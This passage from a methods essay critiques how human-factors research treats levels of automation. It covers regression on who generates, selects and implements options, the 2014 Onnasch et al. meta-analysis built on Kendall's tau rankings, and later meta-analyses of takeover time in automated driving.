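#### Regression on the functions

The remaining option is to leave the level out and enter what the human and the computer do. For an experiment on who generates options, selects one and implements it, the model could be:

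*y* = β₀ + β₁*G*₁ + β₂*G*₂ + β₃*S* + β₄*I* + *e*

*G*₁ is 1 if the human and the computer generate options together, and 0 otherwise. *G*₂ is 1 if the computer generates them alone. *S* is 1 if the computer selects, and *I* is 1 if it implements. When the human does everything, all four variables are 0 and the average is β₀. Generating needs two variables because Endsley and Kaber found that sharing it was worse than leaving it to either the human or the computer alone. A single variable coded 0, 1 and 2 would have forced the average for sharing to be halfway between the other two.

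Each coefficient now measures the effect of a particular change. If β₄ is 5, having the computer do the implementing raises the score by 5 points on average when the other functions stay the same. A designer can use this result, although it is still an effect for these people on this task, because "the computer implements" has a clearer meaning outside the experiment than "one level higher".

The model assumes that the effects add up, so that help with implementing is worth the same whoever does the selecting. Researchers can test this by adding a product such as *S* × *I*. But they need designs that vary the functions separately, and published lists of levels usually don't. Endsley and Kaber's ten levels provide only two checks of whether the effects add up, if each function can have its own effect for sharing and for full automation. If they do add up, the following must hold for the mean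 scores:

- mean at level 5 = mean at level 3 + mean at level 4 − mean at level 2
- mean at level 9 = mean at level 7 + mean at level 8 − mean at level 5

An experiment using the same ten levels can't separate the effect of the first help with monitoring from the effect of the first help with implementing, however many people take part, because both kinds of help begin at the same level.

It is better to choose the designs by function from the start. An experimenter interested in two functions, selecting and implementing, can test all four combinations: the human does both, the computer does both, or each does one, in either arrangement. Every participant then contributes to both comparisons. Under the same assumptions as the table above, this takes about 156 people. A chain of three designs, which automates one function and then the other, needs about 231 to test its two steps equally well.

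The saving disappears if the experiment is mainly about how the functions interact. Detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation would take about 500 people across the four combinations. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since four functions with three arrangements each give 81, some of which make no sense. Most experiments can probably vary at most two or three functions properly.

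### How recent experiments treat level

Recent experimenters often avoid the spacing problem by comparing only two levels. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had the same people carry out a simulated nuclear emergency procedure at two levels of automation and compared their workload. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) compares how well people take over when a lower or higher degree of automation fails.

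With two conditions, all three treatments of level reduce to the same difference between two means. A researcher who numbers the conditions 2 and 7 gets a slope one fifth the size of the difference, but the same p-value. However, the researcher can't detect a best point between the two levels, and if several functions change at once, can't tell which one caused the difference.

Three levels are enough to reveal a peak in performance, but only if the analysis takes the middle level into account. An industry standard divides computerised procedures for nuclear plants into three types by how much they digitise. Hall and colleagues (2023) found some performance benefits for the middle type, which displays plant indicators but has no built-in controls. A test for a linear trend alone could not have detected this benefit, because a linear contrast across three conditions has weights of −1, 0 and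 1 and so ignores the middle condition.

Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment with uncrewed vehicles is closer to a regression on functions. They varied the recommendation and the charts separately, so they didn't have to decide whether charts alone are more automated than a recommendation alone.

Some experiments vary a real quantity, so a number is appropriate. In the forest-fire game by Straitouri and colleagues, for example, a limit of 0.2 lets players choose tiles up to twice as far below the top score as a limit of 0.1 does, and this ratio doesn't depend on anyone's view of automation. A straight line would still have fitted the results badly, because an intermediate amount of help worked best.

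## Using level in a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments and can reveal effects too small for a single experiment to detect. Results on levels of automation are hard to pool because experimenters rarely use the same list of levels. One experiment may compare a warning with a recommendation, while another compares all ten of Endsley and Kaber's levels. Experimenters also measure outcomes in different units, such as seconds, errors and questionnaire scores.

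In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that dealt with both problems by converting everything to ranks. They wanted to test the lumberjack effect, which predicts that a higher degree of automation helps more while it works and does more harm when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Onnasch and colleagues found 18 experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation.

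### Ranking the designs

The ranking starts from the four stages of information processing that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described. In a hospital, for example, a computer can draw attention to an abnormal symptom (gathering information), combine symptoms into a diagnosis (analysing it), recommend a treatment (deciding) and run the pump that delivers a drug (acting).

Onnasch and colleagues make three assumptions, which they call postulates, about the degree of automation:

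- A higher level at the same stage is more automation.
- A later stage is more automation.
- A combination of higher levels and more automated stages is therefore also more automation.

They then consider four kinds of comparison. The hospital examples in this table are illustrations.

| What differs | Design A | Design B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | The computer lists possible diagnoses | The computer gives one diagnosis | B |
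| Stage only | The computer gives one diagnosis | The computer recommends one treatment | B |
| Both, in the same direction | The computer lists possible diagnoses | The computer recommends one treatment | B |
| Both, in opposite directions | The computer gives one diagnosis | The computer lists possible treatments | Neither |

Onnasch and colleagues say that the fourth comparison can't be ranked without measuring both stages and levels on at least an interval scale, and they doubt that anyone can do this. They report that none of the 18 experiments included such a comparison.

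Onnasch and colleagues describe the ranking as one of dominance, but the second postulate, which ranks later stages higher, also orders designs when neither dominates. For example, a computer that only diagnoses does more of the analysis than one that only recommends a treatment, but less of the deciding. They note that designs with automation at a late stage usually have it at the earlier stages too. The later-stage design does dominate when this is true, but otherwise the order depends on the postulate alone.

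The claim that no experiment included the fourth comparison also seems to be wrong. One of the 18 experiments, Endsley and Kaber's from 1999, included all ten levels. Its level 4 has more automation than level 3 at the earlier stage of generating options and less at the later stage of implementing them.

### From results to Kendall's tau

For each experiment, one researcher ranked the designs from least to most automated, giving manual control a rank of 0, and two others checked the ranking. The researchers then sorted the outcomes into five groups. The first was *routine performance*, which is how well the person and the automation together do the main task while the automation works. The others were return-to-manual performance after the automation breaks down completely, performance on a second task, ratings of workload, and situation awareness.

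Onnasch and colleagues then ranked the designs on each outcome by statistical significance. If three designs all differed significantly from one another, the worst got rank 1, the next rank 2 and the best rank 3. If only the best differed significantly from the other two, it got rank 3 and the others each got rank 1.5. They chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and requiring them would have excluded many experiments.

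*Kendall's tau* then measured how well the two rankings agreed. It takes every pair of designs and asks whether the more automated one also did better. Without ties, the formula is:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Tau is +1 if every pair agrees and −1 if every pair disagrees. A common version for tied ranks changes the denominator to √(*a* × *b*), where *a* is the number of pairs not tied on automation and *b* is the number not tied on the outcome. Suppose the most automated of three designs does significantly better than the other two, which tie on the outcome. Two pairs agree and none disagrees, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2) = .82.

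Finally, Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome, weighting every experiment equally, and used a one-tailed t-test to check whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction. The p-values below are calculated from their t-values.

| Outcome | Experiments | Positive, zero and negative taus | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12, 3, 1 | +.51 | < .001 |
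| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | 2, 2, 5 | −.34 | .03 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | 3, 5, 0 | +.29 | .04 |
| Workload | 12 | 2, 4, 6 | −.24 | .11 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2, 4, 5 | −.29 | .05 |

The benefit for routine performance is clear, but the other results are much less certain. For workload, the original table gives p = .056, but the t-value of −1.284 printed above it corresponds to a p-value of about .11. The p-value for situation awareness is almost exactly .05, the usual threshold. With a two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, the p-value for return-to-manual performance would be about .06.

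The original paper also gives two values for the second task, .291 in its table and +.03 in its text. The table must be right, because the eight taus (.913, .707, .707 and five zeros) average .291.

The experiments are also less independent than the t-tests assume. Mica Endsley or David Kaber co-wrote five of the 18, including the only two in which workload rose with the degree of automation and the only two in which situation awareness improved. If something about their simulations or methods produces such results, the meta-analysis counts its effect more than once.

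The measure of situation awareness also overlaps with performance. It combines direct questions about the state of the system with errors such as following wrong advice from the computer, which Onnasch and colleagues treated as signs that the person had lost situation awareness. An experiment could therefore show a "loss of situation awareness" when its only evidence was that people had failed to catch the automation's mistakes. Such a result can't independently explain why they failed.

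### Crossing from information to action

Onnasch and colleagues looked for features that might explain why some experiments showed a stronger trade-off than others. The number of tasks, the participants' expertise and the way the display showed the automation's work made no detectable difference. The strength of the trade-off did seem to depend on whether the designs crossed the boundary between *information support*, in which the computer gathers or analyses information, and *action support*, in which it helps to choose or carry out an action.

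For the six experiments that compared designs on both sides of this boundary, Onnasch and colleagues report an average tau of +.68 for routine performance, up from +.51, and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, down from −.34. They suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation and so better prepared to take over. They advise designers who are seriously worried about breakdowns to keep people involved in selecting and carrying out actions.

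The explanation is plausible, but the −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the other four didn't measure return-to-manual performance. The two taus were −.816 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, co-wrote the meta-analysis. Without these two experiments, the average tau for return-to-manual performance weakens from −.34 to −.17 across the remaining seven, with a one-tailed p-value of about .14. Much of the pooled evidence that people recover worse from a higher degree of automation therefore comes from a single research group.

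The routine figure for the six is also slightly wrong. Their taus in the paper's table are .707, 0, .913, 1, .837 and 1, which average .74, not .68. The correction makes the benefit a little larger, so it doesn't weaken the argument.

The researchers also chose this comparison *post hoc*, after seeing the data. They had tried several other ways of dividing the experiments, and the more divisions they tried, the more likely one was to look important by chance. New experiments that cross the boundary and include a breakdown would be a much better test than further analysis of the same six.

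### What ranks protect against

Ranks solve the spacing problem. In the earlier example of four groups at levels 1, 4, 5 and 7, the slope was 3.3 or 1.6 depending on how the researcher numbered the groups. Tau is +1 with either numbering, and with any other that keeps the order, because the scores rise at every step.

But a tau of +1 can stand for different changes. Suppose one experiment moves from a warning to a recommendation and another moves from approval to a veto, and performance improves in both. Each has a tau of +1, and so does their average. A designer deciding whether to replace approval with a veto needs only the second experiment's result, and can't recover it from the average.

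Tau also discards the size of the effect. Suppose two experiments each compare two designs. In the first, with 2,000 people, accuracy rises from 80% to 81%, and the difference is significant. In the second, with 12 people, it rises from 60% to 75%, which isn't significant. The first experiment gets +1 and the second gets 0, although the improvement in the second is fifteen times as large.

Experiments with two designs can score only −1, 0 or +1, whereas an experiment with ten designs can score almost anything between −1 and +1 and rarely reaches either end. With equal weighting, the simplest experiments therefore get some of the most extreme scores. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, the simulated air traffic control study mentioned earlier, found that people resolved conflicts missed by the automation faster after using the lower degree of automation.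 Under the 2014 method, a significant difference would count as −1 whether they were faster by half a second or by half a minute.

A tau of 0 is ambiguous too. It can mean that the designs performed equally well, that the experiment was too small to detect a difference, or that performance rose and then fell. For example, if the middle design of three is significantly better than the other two, which tie, one pair agrees and one disagrees, so tau is 0.

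Onnasch and colleagues question the common advice that medium levels of automation are best, because each increase in the degree of automation seems to bring more risk when the automation fails. An average of taus can show that performance tends to fall along the ranking, but not that it falls at every step. It can also hide a peak. In Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, for example, the tau for routine performance is +.64, even though operators dealt with the most targets at levels 2 and 3.

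### How much the order can change the result

The three incomparable pairs in Endsley and Kaber's list allow six orders of its ten levels. If no outcomes tie, replacing the published order with any of the other five changes tau by at most 4/45, or about .09. Ten levels make 45 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair turns an agreement into a disagreement or vice versa, which changes tau by 2/45, or about .04. None of the other five orders reverses more than two pairs of the published one.

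That barely affects the pooled result. The average for routine performance comes from 16 experiments, so a change of .09 in one of them moves the average by less than .01. Tied outcomes shrink the denominator, which can make the change somewhat larger, but the average would still hardly move.

The order matters much more when an experimenter tests only the levels that are hard to rank. Suppose an experiment compares levels 6, 7 and 8, their average scores are 10, 14 and 11, and all the differences are significant.

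| Order, from least to most automated | Scores in that order | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 8 | 14, 10, 11 | 1 | 2 | −.33 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 10, 14, 11 | 2 | 1 | +.33 |
| 6, 8, 7 | 10, 11, 14 | 3 | 0 | +1 |

Depending on how the levels are ordered, the same data can count as evidence that more automation hurts, that it helps somewhat, or that it helps at every step. If this were one of nine experiments in a meta-analysis, changing the order could move the average by up to .15, nearly half the size of the −.34 for return-to-manual performance.

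A disputed order therefore matters little in a long list with few incomparable pairs, but it is a serious problem in a short list where every pair is incomparable. A meta-analyst can check how much it matters by calculating tau under every order that dominance allows.

### Experts in realistic settings

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. To argue against levels, Jamieson and Skraaning took the other four, added their own experiment with nuclear operators, and used the same ranking method.

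| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel without expertise in the task | −.82 | 0 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Military personnel with some relevant expertise | 0 | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured |
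| Skraaning and Jamieson | Licensed nuclear operators | 0 | +1 |

Only one of the five shows the expected benefit for routine performance, and none shows a loss of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may be useful for simple work, and add that its predictions for laboratory tasks would probably look better without the realistic experiments.

The published taus confirm this. Without the four realistic experiments, the average for routine performance rises from +.51 to +.66, and the average for situation awareness falls from −.29 to −.40. In those four alone, the average for routine performance is only +.05. The pooled +.51 therefore combines a strong trend among students with almost no trend in more realistic work.

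However, the zeros don't show that the degree of automation makes no difference to experts. The method gives 0 to an experiment that found nothing significant, and realistic experiments are often small. With Cummings and Mitchell's three people per design, two designs have to differ by about 1.9 standard deviations to reach significance, even if the test uses the variation among everyone in the experiment. Most effects a designer would care about are smaller.

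Jamieson and Skraaning say they have lingering doubts about whether the ranking method can support any conclusions about the degree of automation. Their own entry in the table is a good reason for doubt. It gives situation awareness a tau of +1 across their four conditions, so under the 2014 rules every condition must differ significantly from the next. If the comparisons share one estimate of error, that would require an F-value of at least about 13, but the experiment's F-value was 2.68. They cite a linear contrast in support, but it can't show that every pair of conditions differs.

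Jamieson and Skraaning later published the experiment in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), presenting it as a test of the lumberjack effect with experts doing realistic work.

Wickens and colleagues objected in their reply that the procedure system never failed, but they conceded the main point about the meta-analysis. They called the lack of real operators in complex settings an "obvious drawback" and explained that few such data existed in 2013. They also pointed out that the nuclear experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't provide the comparison between normal operation and failure that the lumberjack effect is about. They consider it an open question whether the effect applies to complex work.

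Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Neither side had enough evidence to settle the question.

The 2014 paper had already acknowledged that 18 experiments were few and that ranks couldn't show whether the trade-off followed a straight line. It also noted that treating results as either significant or not may have led it to underestimate trends within an experiment. It described ranks as the only way to get a quantitative result from the available data, and called for more controlled experiments before anyone tried to build a finer scale. But it didn't warn designers that its results may not apply to complex work, and that omission is a large part of Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint.

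### Later meta-analyses of automated driving

Research on cars has the advantage of one widely used list, the six SAE levels. It also has an outcome that hardly needs converting, *takeover time*, which is how long a driver takes to resume control after a warning or a critical event. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies and could keep them in seconds instead of reducing them to ranks.

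Zhang and colleagues coded the level as 0 for SAE Level 2 and 1 for Level 3 or above. Since the car monitors the road only from Level 3 upwards, the code in effect records whether the driver or the car does the monitoring. With only two values, it needs no assumption about the spacing of the levels, but it treats Levels 3, 4 and 5 as the same. Zhang and colleagues also took each level from the original paper, so the code is only as consistent as the papers' use of the labels.

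Drivers took over in 2.80 seconds on average at Level 3 or above and 2.14 seconds at Level 2. Studies at the higher levels were also much more likely to have the car issue a takeover request (a rank correlation of .65), and they tended to give drivers more time before a collision (.35) and another activity to do (.34). Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a model that adjusted for several differences, including how urgent the situation was and whether drivers were holding a device. It predicted 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above and 1.62 seconds at Level 2 under otherwise typical conditions.

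The remaining half-second is hard to interpret because some of the differences that the model adjusts for are part of what the levels mean. A Level 3 car is supposed to let the driver do something else, so removing the effect of that activity also removes part of the effect of the level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer time budgets, less urgency and more involvement in other activities may together cause the slower responses.

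The comparisons within studies are easier to interpret, because the researchers in each study changed one thing and held the rest constant. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, and having more time available added 1.35 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over than the first. A slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one, since drivers who have more time may use it to check their mirrors.

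Like Onnasch and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues gave every study equal weight. They argued that a few studies with more than 100 participants would otherwise dominate the many with about 20. That is a reasonable defence of equal weights, but it doesn't address the loss of effect sizes, which Zhang and colleagues avoided by keeping their measurements in seconds.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later review by Sekadakis and Yannis, covers 51 studies at SAE Levels 2 and 3. Its abstract lists SAE level among the factors examined and gives effect sizes for several others, but not for level. The effect of traffic shows how much coding matters. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeover times were about 11% shorter in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model predicts that they are 20% longer (2.58 seconds instead of 2.15) when the driver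 has to take other road users into account. Both could be right, because Sekadakis and Yannis coded the volume of traffic, while Zhang and colleagues coded its effect on the driver's decision.

#### Pooling different lists

*Changes in Non-Driving-Related Activities from Conditional to Full Automation* (Cai, Anjani and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 39 studies of what people do, or say they would do, in self-driving cars. The studies were sorted by SAE level. Some had used other lists of levels, so Cai and colleagues converted those labels to SAE levels. For example, they counted "highly automated driving" in one German list as SAE Level 3, and "fully automated driving" in the same list as a mixture of Levels 4 and 5. They kept studies with mixed levels in separate categories, which is more careful than forcing each study into a single level.

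| SAE level | Average percentage for an activity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 3 and 4 mixed | 27% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 4 and 5 mixed | 28% |
| 5 | 39% |

Cai and colleagues report a positive correlation between level of automation and diversity of activities. The averages rise from Level 3 to Level 4 and then fall slightly, so tau for the three unmixed levels would be +.33. The averages also measure how common the activities were, not how many different activities people did.

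If only the level mattered, studies that mixed Levels 4 and 5 would have averaged between 39% and 41%, but they averaged 28%. Cai and colleagues suggest that merging levels may lower the averages, but merging alone can't produce an average below those of both levels. The studies must differ in other ways, such as which activities they asked about and whether they used a survey or a driving simulator. Those differences could also account for some of the rise between Levels 3 and 4.

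A meta-analyst can avoid the ranking problem by focusing on one level. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) concentrates on SAE Level 2, which is partial automation, so it doesn't need to rank the levels. Level 2 cars can still differ in how they monitor and warn the driver.

Research on trust would run into the same difficulties if someone used level to explain the results. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* pools studies of human-like features, such as a voice. Suppose most of the cars with voices were at Level 4 and most of those without were at Level 2. A meta-analyst would then struggle to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the car taking over the monitoring, and coding level as a single number wouldn't show which change mattered.

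### Coding the experiments by function

A new meta-analysis could keep the original levels as labels and record separately what the human and the computer did in each condition. The table below combines the distinctions that have mattered in the experiments so far.

| What to record | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Gathering and analysing information | Human, both or computer |
| Generating options | Human, both or computer; how many options the computer shows; whether the human may go outside them |
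| Selecting an option | Human, both or computer |
| Starting the action | Human; computer after approval; computer unless vetoed, with the length of the veto window; computer alone |
| Feedback | Always, on request, when the computer decides, or never; what it contains |
| Failure | Which function failed, and whether the human got a warning |

Two people should code each condition from the description of the method, without seeing the results, and report how often they agreed. They should enter "not reported" when the description lacks the information they need, because guessing from the level number would bring back the problem the coding is meant to solve.

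The row on failure keeps a broken valve apart from a broken procedure system, so that a meta-analyst doesn't pool them as "automation failure".

The meta-analyst next compares conditions within each experiment and picks out pairs that differ in only one row. Reynolds's comparison of approval with a veto belongs with other experiments on starting the action. Endsley and Kaber's levels 5, 6 and 8 belong with experiments on selecting. The meta-analyst can then average effects of the same kind and report the effect of changing who selects separately from the effect of changing who starts the action.

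Each comparison needs an effect size and a measure of its uncertainty. Where a paper reports only a t-value for two separate groups of *n* people, the standardized difference between them is:

*d* = *t* × √(2/*n*)

With 20 people per group and a t-value of 2.5, *d* is about 0.79, so the groups differ by about 0.79 standard deviations. If the paper reports only that the difference wasn't significant, the meta-analyst still knows that *d* lies between about −0.64 and 0.64. Entering that range is more honest than entering 0, because the range includes effects large enough to matter. The calculation doesn't work for an F-value that covers three or more conditions, because that value doesn't show which conditions differed. The meta-analyst then needs the means and standard deviations or the original data.

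Several comparisons may come from the same participants. The 12 single-function pairs among Endsley and Kaber's levels would, for example. Treating these pairs as 12 independent experiments would exaggerate the evidence, so the model has to group comparisons by experiment and, ideally, by laboratory.

A meta-analyst can still use experiments that change several functions at once in a regression on functions, provided that other experiments vary those functions separately. Otherwise, the meta-analyst can report only the combined effect of the changes.

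A meta-analyst who still wants an overall trend can calculate one from designs that form a chain. If an experiment includes incomparable designs, the analyst can leave some of those designs out, or repeat the calculation for every order that dominance allows and report the lowest and highest results.

The main drawback of this procedure is that it leaves few experiments in each group. Dividing 18 experiments among five functions gives an average of fewer than four each, and some of them didn't measure what happens when the automation fails. The 2014 comparison of information support with action support was a simple version of coding by function, and it had only two experiments for estimating the effect on return-to-manual performance.
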